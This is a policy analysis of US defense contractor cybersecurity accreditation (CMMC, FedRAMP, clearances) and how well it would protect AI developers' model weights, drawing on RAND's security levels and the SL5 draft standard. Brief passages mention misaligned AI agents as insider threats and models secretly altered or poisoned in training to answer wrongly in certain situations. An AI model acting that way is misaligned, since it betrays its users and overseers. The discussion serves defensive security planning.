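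GAO has since closed its recommendations on sharing incident records and on getting fuller reports from contractors. Officials from DC3 and Cyber Command now exchange incident information regularly, and the department has been briefing contractors on how to report and offering them free security services. However, there seems to be no newer public estimate of how complete the contractors' reports are. DC3's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 1,296 threat reports the center produced and 170,503 technical signs of intrusion it identified, but does not give the number of incidents contractors reported.

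### What the department measures about CMMC

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 required the Department of Defense to develop quantitative metrics for how well its contractor cybersecurity program reduced the loss of controlled unclassified information. In December 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department had no such metrics for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and was tracking outputs, such as the number of trained assessors. GAO suggested measuring outcomes instead, for example whether hackers were stealing data from contractors' networks less often.

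GAO now lists that recommendation as implemented. In March 2023 the CMMC office developed metrics on adoption, quality, capacity and cost. It also planned to map anonymized assessment results to the NIST requirements to help judge how effective particular requirements are.

The assessment data should show how many companies pass, what it costs them and which requirements they fail most often. But the data can't show whether companies that pass lose less data unless someone combines them with records of intrusions. Anonymizing the assessments makes the two harder to combine, because an analyst has to know which company each result belongs to. GAO seems to have accepted a plan to study outcomes in place of a measure of them.

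### Insurance claims in Britain

The closest data on whether accreditation reduces intrusions come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organizations on five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on users' access and defenses against malicious software. The British government says that organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims.

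The difference is large, and at least some of it is probably due to certification. But careful organizations are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would probably have made fewer insurance claims even without one. Small British organizations can also receive some insurance automatically when they certify, so the certified group may include many that would not otherwise have bought a policy.

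The bigger difficulty for defense contractors is that insurance claims can miss espionage. A company claims when criminals lock its files or trick it into sending money, because it notices the attack and has a bill to pay. If a foreign intelligence service copies its drawings, the company may never find out, and its factory keeps running. Suppose that each year a company has a 5 percent chance of a criminal attack that leads to a claim and a 5 percent chance of a theft by a state that does not. If certification cut the first risk by 92 percent and left the second unchanged, claims would fall by 92 percent, but the combined risk would fall only from about 10 percent to about 5.4 percent. The combined risk would fall by an even smaller proportion for a company that spies were more likely to target.

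### Why the safer companies can look worse

American data would have similar problems. Certified companies probably hold more of the data that foreign states want, and they may be larger, with more accounts and laptops to attack. An analyst could partly correct for this by comparing companies of similar size that work on the same weapons programs.

Differences in detection are harder to correct for. Certification should make a company better at noticing intruders because it requires keeping and reviewing logs. The Cyber AB's *Cyber AB News* (2026) claims that log monitoring combined with automated responses lets a company detect an intrusion in minutes instead of months. If so, a certified company will report intrusions that an uncertified one would miss.

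Suppose that hackers breach 10 percent of certified companies and 20 percent of uncertified ones each year. Certified companies notice and report 60 percent of their breaches, and the others notice and report 20 percent. The reported rates are 6 percent for certified companies and 4 percent for uncertified ones. Certification has halved the risk, but someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that it raised the risk by half.

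The FBI's own investigations are a second source of information that could correct this, because they uncover some intrusions whether or not the victim notices. In the example below, the FBI finds a quarter of the breaches in each group.

| | 1,000 certified companies | 1,000 uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual breaches in a year | 100 | 200 |
| Breaches the companies find | 60 | 40 |
| Breaches the FBI finds | 25 | 50 |
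| Breaches on both lists | 15 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 60 × 25 ÷ 15 = 100 | 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200 |

The analyst sees only the three middle rows. Among the certified companies, 15 of the 25 breaches on the FBI's list are also on the companies' list, which suggests that these companies find about 60 percent of their breaches. Dividing the 60 they found by 60 percent gives 100, the true number. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

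The method works only if the two lists are independent. If clumsy hackers are likely to appear on both lists and skilled ones on neither, the estimate will be too low and will omit the breaches officials most want to know about. The method would still be much better than comparing raw reports. The Senate committee had lists from both the FBI and DC3, so the government could have tried something similar in 2014.

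A breach discovered after a company is certified may have begun before certification. DC3's *DIB-VDP MyteByte* (2026) describes a flaw in Cisco equipment that many defense companies use to connect their sites. A state-linked group had been exploiting the flaw since 2023, but it came to light only in 2026, and the attackers could erase the evidence. If they entered a company's network before it was certified in 2025 and were found afterward, the company would seem to have been breached while certified. Analysts should date an intrusion by when it began, but the victim's logs may not go back that far.

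### How many companies a comparison needs

Even with perfect reporting, a small study could mistake luck for an effect. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing one that isn't there. If the yearly breach rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

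| Reported rate, uncertified | Reported rate, certified | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | about 150 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | about 5,300 |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | about 16,000 |

About 2,000 companies held a Level 2 certificate by August 2026, enough for the government to detect a fall in the annual intrusion rate from 4 percent to 2 percent within a year. But the actual rate may be much lower. The 1,500 mandatory reports up to 2021 amount to about 240 a year, or about 0.3 percent of the roughly 80,000 companies that the department expected to need a certificate. If certification halved that rate, a study would need about eight times as many certified companies as there are to detect the change.

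The Senate inquiry found a much higher rate, with 3 of its 11 contractors having detected intrusions within a few months. A study could therefore focus on companies that foreign states attack often, such as those that design submarines or fighter aircraft. If a quarter of them reported an intrusion each year, about 150 certified and 150 uncertified companies would be enough to detect a halving of the rate. But it might be hard to find 150 uncertified companies doing comparable work, and the result might not apply to a machine shop that makes brackets.

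As with Level 3, testing would be quicker. GAO reports that in August 2025 more than 500 contractors were using a free NSA service that automatically imitates hackers to find weaknesses inside a company's network. If the software reached a chosen file at 60 percent of uncertified companies and 40 percent of certified ones, about 95 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Variation in how well companies notice intruders would not distort the result, because the testers know when they have succeeded. However, the companies in the service are volunteers, and the results would apply more to ordinary attackers than to a state with a secret software flaw, because an automated tool mostly tries known methods.

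### The records the government would have to join

The government already holds most of the information that a study would need, but different offices keep it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed scores in the Supplier Performance Risk System | Defense Department | The compliance that each company claims |
| Level 2 and Level 3 assessment results | Defense Department, in a separate database | The compliance that an outsider confirmed, and when |
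| Mandatory incident reports | DC3 | Intrusions that companies found |
| Investigations and warnings to victims | FBI | Intrusions that companies may have missed |
| Clearances and security reviews | DCSA | Which companies have clearances, and how their reviews went |
| Contract records | Defense Department | Company size and the programs it works on |

Matching incident reports to accreditation records should be feasible. DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the company's federal identification number, a code for the facility, its clearance level and the outcome of the incident. Voluntary reports are harder to use because DC3 shares the sender's identity only with the sender's consent, but DC3 could match those reports itself and release only totals.

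The main gap is that DC3's list does not include the CMMC identifier of the breached system. If hackers took over a sales laptop at the pump company, whose enclave covers only 40 of its 500 employees, an analyst could not easily tell whether they had entered the certified part of the network. It would be sensible to count both breaches of the certified system and any loss of CUI from the company. Breaches of the certified system show how well the requirements protect the systems that have to meet them. Loss of CUI matters more to the military, which loses the drawings whichever computer they were on.

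The suspension of third-party certification in July 2026 may have created a useful comparison group, because some companies had probably prepared for an assessment that autumn and then put it off. These companies should resemble the newly certified ones more closely than contractors that never sought certification do. Comparing the two groups over the next three years would help show what the assessor's visit adds. It would show little about the effect of the 110 requirements themselves, because both groups had prepared to meet them. To measure that effect, the department would need to compare later intrusions at companies that DIBCAC or a third-party assessor had found to differ widely in compliance.

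## What accreditation would establish about an AI developer

The defense regimes protect information that the government gives to a company or pays it to produce, which often excludes an AI developer's most valuable asset, its model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. If a developer trained the model for its own business, the weights are not controlled unclassified information (CUI). Officials could not normally classify them either, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. The regimes therefore affect AI developers mainly when they sell to the government.

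### AI services that agencies already use

Agencies mostly use advanced AI models as cloud services. In 2024 Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's government cloud, had reached FedRAMP High. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that agencies could use its Claude models through Amazon's government cloud for work at FedRAMP High and at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, Level 5 is the department's highest level for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Also in June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who work in classified environments.

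In both FedRAMP examples, the authorized cloud belongs to Microsoft or Amazon, not to the company that trained the model. The assessors examined the servers that receive an agency's questions and documents, run the model and return its answers. The FedRAMP level depends on the government's data, not on the value of the weights to a foreign state. The weights get some protection because a copy has to be on the assessed servers. But the developer's own training clusters normally hold no agency data, so they would fall outside the assessment.

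An agency can also run a model with public weights on an authorized cloud. Precision Federal, a vendor, gives the example of Meta's Llama models on Amazon's government cloud and warns customers that they remain responsible for every control on the model itself. Public weights don't need protection from theft, but the agency still has to make sure that nobody has tampered with its copy.

### Section 1513 and the missing framework

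In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to require contractors to follow it. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies the framework to any AI system the department acquires and to "all associated components" involved in developing and using it, including source code, weights, development methods, training data and the software for evaluating the system. This definition is much wider than that of CUI because it does not depend on who produced the weights or for whom.

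The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. Contractors that hold these systems would have to protect them to a similar standard as national security systems, which are roughly the government's own classified, intelligence and military systems. The department has to draw on NIST's existing standards and, as far as feasible, build the framework as an extension of programs such as CMMC. It then has to amend DFARS or take similar action to make the framework binding on contractors.

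The act also requires the department to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefit of better security. Suppose a requirement would delay a model by a month, at a cost of $500 million, and would lower the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. It would be worth imposing only if a theft would cost the country more than $10 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.05). Nobody has a reliable figure for either the chance or the cost of a theft, so officials could use the same test to justify strict rules or weak ones.

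If a developer keeps copies of the same weights in several places, the act does not plainly state whether the rules apply to all of them or only to the copy that serves the department, so the department would have to decide. The act calls for rules "narrowly tailored" to what each company develops, stores or hosts, which a developer could cite to argue for the narrower reading. The definition also starts from a system that the department has acquired, so it would not cover a newer model that the developer uses only in-house.

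Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the act sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It notes that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense authorization act, for fiscal 2020, and that its requirements entered contracts almost six years later. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. CMMC is also under review, so the framework has to extend a program that may change.

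The act required a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article, noted that the date had passed. Neither the update nor the framework appears to be public as of early December 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the department to write a policy for the security of the AI it uses, covering threats such as tampering and the extraction of models, and to report to Congress by August 31 on how well its current practices work. That report does not appear to be public either.

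Other government work in 2026 would put less pressure on developers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, but developers would not have to follow it. The Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for access to the most advanced models before their release. That access should help officials learn what a model can do, but not necessarily how well its developer guards it.

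Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill that would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and for a study of whether the government should develop such systems itself in one highly secure project. A project like that would avoid the question of how to accredit private developers, but the government would have to secure it.

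### RAND's five security levels

CMMC and FedRAMP levels depend mainly on how sensitive the information is. The research organization RAND (2024) instead defined security levels for AI model weights by the attackers each level should stop. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. For each of the five levels, they listed minimum measures, some of which are existing government standards.

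| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of government standards on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Lowest level of CISA's model for "zero trust", which means verifying every request for access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, the basis of CMMC Level 2; CMMC Level 3 |
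| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Each standard is only one item in a long list of requirements, so CMMC Level 3 status alone does not bring a company to SL3. The company would also have to keep the weights on dedicated machines, let authorized staff use them only through interfaces that make copying hard, and hire an elite outside team to attack its defenses. FedRAMP High alone likewise does not bring a service to SL4, which also calls for four independent layers of security, a team that can discover unknown software flaws, and repeated attempts by the developer to steal its own weights.

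A facility clearance alone does not correspond to any of the levels, because it is a finding about the company, not its computer systems. The rules for storing Top Secret intelligence are closer to SL5, but they would apply to a developer's weights only if the developer kept them in a facility accredited to store such intelligence.

NIST wrote the enhanced requirements behind CMMC Level 3 to address state attackers, but RAND put CMMC Level 3 among the measures for its SL3, which covers criminals and insiders. Both judgments are reasonable, because the enhanced requirements can make a state's work harder without stopping it. RAND estimated that eight of its 38 attack methods are probably beyond SL3 attackers but within reach of states. A developer that advertised CMMC Level 3 as protection against foreign intelligence services would be claiming more than RAND's experts would support.

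The largest practical difference between RAND's measures and the defense standards is a limit on how much data can leave. One of RAND's options at SL3 is to let staff run any program on a server that holds the weights, but to limit its output to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 285 years, compared with little more than two hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. RAND cautions that thieves could compress the weights or use only part of them, and advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the weights would still take 28 years. The 110 requirements behind CMMC Level 2 include no comparable limit, since drawings are small and engineers need to send them to each other.

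RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, includes multifactor login for accounts with sensitive access. Russian hackers got into Microsoft's corporate email in 2023 through a forgotten test account that lacked multifactor login. A developer could install most of the expensive measures in SL4 and still lose its weights through a similar mistake.

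The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about whether a developer has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. RAND calls its lists neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and they have no official assessor. If a developer announces that it has reached SL3, outsiders have about as much assurance as they get from a contractor's self-assessed score.

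### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Former officials and security staff from AI companies have since tried to work out what it would take. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026.

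Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would put the developer's work with its most capable models on an isolated network. The model weights would sit there in separate enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and a physical limit on bandwidth would keep anyone from sending them out quickly. The buildings would follow the government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against equipment that picks up stray radio signals.

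The draft is an addition to the same NIST catalogue that FedRAMP uses, and a later version will show how it relates to Impact Level 6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a separate online list of controls, starts from Impact Level 6 and changes and adds to it. A developer approved to run a Secret cloud service would therefore have done some of the work needed for SL5, but a good deal would remain.

One difference from the government's rules is that Thiergart and colleagues have the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a building. This lets a private company start without a government sponsor, but the approver works for the company that wants the building to open. The experience of defense contractors that graded their own security is good reason to worry about this arrangement.

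The draft also replaces government clearances with five levels of private vetting, which it describes as the best approximation a private company can achieve. It leaves open whether this vetting would be good enough without government help. Its other open questions include how to find data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model in training, which developers cannot do reliably, and whether the limit on bandwidth would make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

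In its latest work, RAND is more optimistic about running a finished model securely than about developing one. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed only to run trained models at SL5, using equipment that lets data travel in one direction, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The buildings would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, where a customer may accept those limits. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work in such a building.

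Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Reaching it would still leave a developer's know-how exposed. Another RAND report extends the framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques that let a developer train a better model. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a developer cannot keep them on a few guarded machines. A rival state that learned the techniques would still need a great deal of computing power to train its own model, while one that stole the weights could use the model at once.

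### A developer with one accredited copy

A hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees has one leading model. It keeps a copy of the model's weights for defense customers in an enclave with 50 staff and its own login service. The enclave passes a CMMC Level 3 assessment, and the service running there has a FedRAMP High authorization. The same weights are also in use in four places outside the enclave.

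| Where the weights are | Who works with them | Inside the assessed boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense enclave | 50 staff and government users | Yes |
| Training cluster | Engineers who are building the next version | No |
| Research cluster | 300 researchers who modify and test the model | No |
| Internal tools | All 2,000 employees | No |
| Public service | Customers around the world | No |

The developer has done nothing improper, because the other four places hold no CUI and CMMC does not require them to be assessed. The next table shows the useful facts that accreditation establishes about the enclave.

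| What an outsider can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Government assessors found the required measures in place in the enclave | Whether any of those measures are in place elsewhere |
| The developer must report an intrusion that affects defense information within 72 hours | Whether it would report the theft of the same weights from the research cluster |
| A senior official affirms the enclave's compliance every year and may face a fraud case if it is false | Whether anyone is legally answerable for the company's other security promises |
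| Experts try to break into the enclave at least once a year | How far they got, and how long a state would need |

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose that each year a state has a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the enclave and a 5 percent chance of stealing them from each of the four other places that hold a copy, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the weights are stolen in a given year is then about 19.4 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁴). Without the enclave it would be about 18.5 percent, so adding the best-protected copy slightly raises the risk. If all five places were as secure as the enclave, the chance would be about 4.9 percent.

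Apart from the risk of theft, the research cluster matters to the Defense Department because the department's copy of the model came from there. An intruder who secretly altered the model during training could make it give wrong answers in certain situations, and staff would then carry the altered weights into the enclave. A check that the file had not changed on the way would pass, as with the SolarWinds updates, because the alteration came earlier.

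If the department wrote the Section 1513 rules to cover every copy of a model it buys, the rules would reach all five places. The developer could then secure the whole company, or sell the department a separate model and keep its newest one outside the rules. Selling a separate model would be cheaper, but it would leave the model that a foreign state most wants with no new protection. A rule could avoid this by covering any developer whose models pass a certain level of capability, whether or not the government is a customer, but that would need a new law.

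### Arguments over defense-style accreditation

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including facility clearance, the DFARS clause and FedRAMP, as possible models for AI developers. They note that several developers have published security commitments, but these are not legally binding and vary by company. Because competition is intense, a developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

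Legal liability is probably the most useful thing the defense regimes could add. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received a share of the settlement, but an employee who knows that an AI developer has broken a voluntary promise about its weights has no comparable incentive to report it. A contract requiring the promised measures would create that incentive.

Inspecting AI developers should also be easier than inspecting ordinary contractors. CMMC had too few assessors for the companies it covered, but so few companies develop the most advanced models that the Defense Department's own assessors could visit each one every year. The assessors could also learn a developer's systems well enough to ask about forgotten test accounts and extra copies of the weights. Mandatory reporting would help too, because when one developer found an intruder, the FBI and other agencies could warn the others.

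Government vetting would give developers information they can't get themselves. A private company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. The SL5 draft suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority as ways to get that help. Vetting would still miss some spies, as it did with Ana Montes, so developers would still need limits on copying. Clearances also don't cover the AI agents that developers give access to. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct insider threat that their draft does not yet specifically address.

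One of the main objections is that AI developers recruit around the world, but normally only US citizens can get a clearance. If half of the 300 researchers in the example were foreign citizens, requiring clearances for the research cluster would remove 150 people from their work, and some might take their knowledge to a rival. The objection is weaker against the rules for CUI, which do not generally require citizenship, although export controls restrict who may see much military technology. Private vetting could also cover foreign employees, but it would probably reveal the least about them because much of their history is abroad.

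Accreditation could also be too slow, since a developer may release several models in the time that a first authorization takes. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar burden, and could keep small companies out of the market. But a competitor that steals the weights avoids the whole cost of developing the model. Assessors could approve how a developer handles all its models instead of approving each one, much as the Defense Department does with continuous authorization. That would remove most of the delay from paperwork, but the security work itself, such as testing and signing every program that touches the weights, would still take time.

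The regimes also depend on companies wanting government work. Mitch and colleagues point out that demanding standards may drive suppliers away, and that firms that don't rely on classified work can decline it. An AI developer with many commercial customers could decline it too. Supporters of Section 1513 hope that the department is a big enough buyer to change the market. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argues that the provision gives vendors a reason to build in security from the start. Both views could be right, since a developer may accept moderate requirements to win a defense contract but refuse the stricter ones that would protect it against attacks by a state.

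Accreditation could also make outsiders overconfident. A customer or legislator who hears that a developer has passed CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High may think its weights are safe from foreign intelligence services. In the example, those approvals cover one of the five copies of the weights. Attackers may also improve while a certificate is valid, as AISI's tests of AI hacking have shown. The risk is greatest if accreditation persuades Congress that it doesn't need to do more.

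A developer could reduce this confusion by publishing a list of the kinds of places where it keeps its model weights and the assessments that cover each one. The list would not need to give addresses or describe the defenses. The Defense Department could ask for it before signing a contract, even without a finished framework. The department would at least learn whether the approvals in a developer's sales material apply to the systems where the developer trains the model.

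Anyone choosing an accreditation regime for AI developers has little evidence of how well each one works. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of the seven regimes produced the best security, because there was too little public data on how companies under them performed. The protection of model weights can be tested directly. RAND's list for SL4 includes automated and manual attempts to take the weights out of the developer's systems. A government team could make the same attempts at each developer, starting from an ordinary researcher's account outside any accredited enclave, and measure how much of the model it could remove before anyone noticed.
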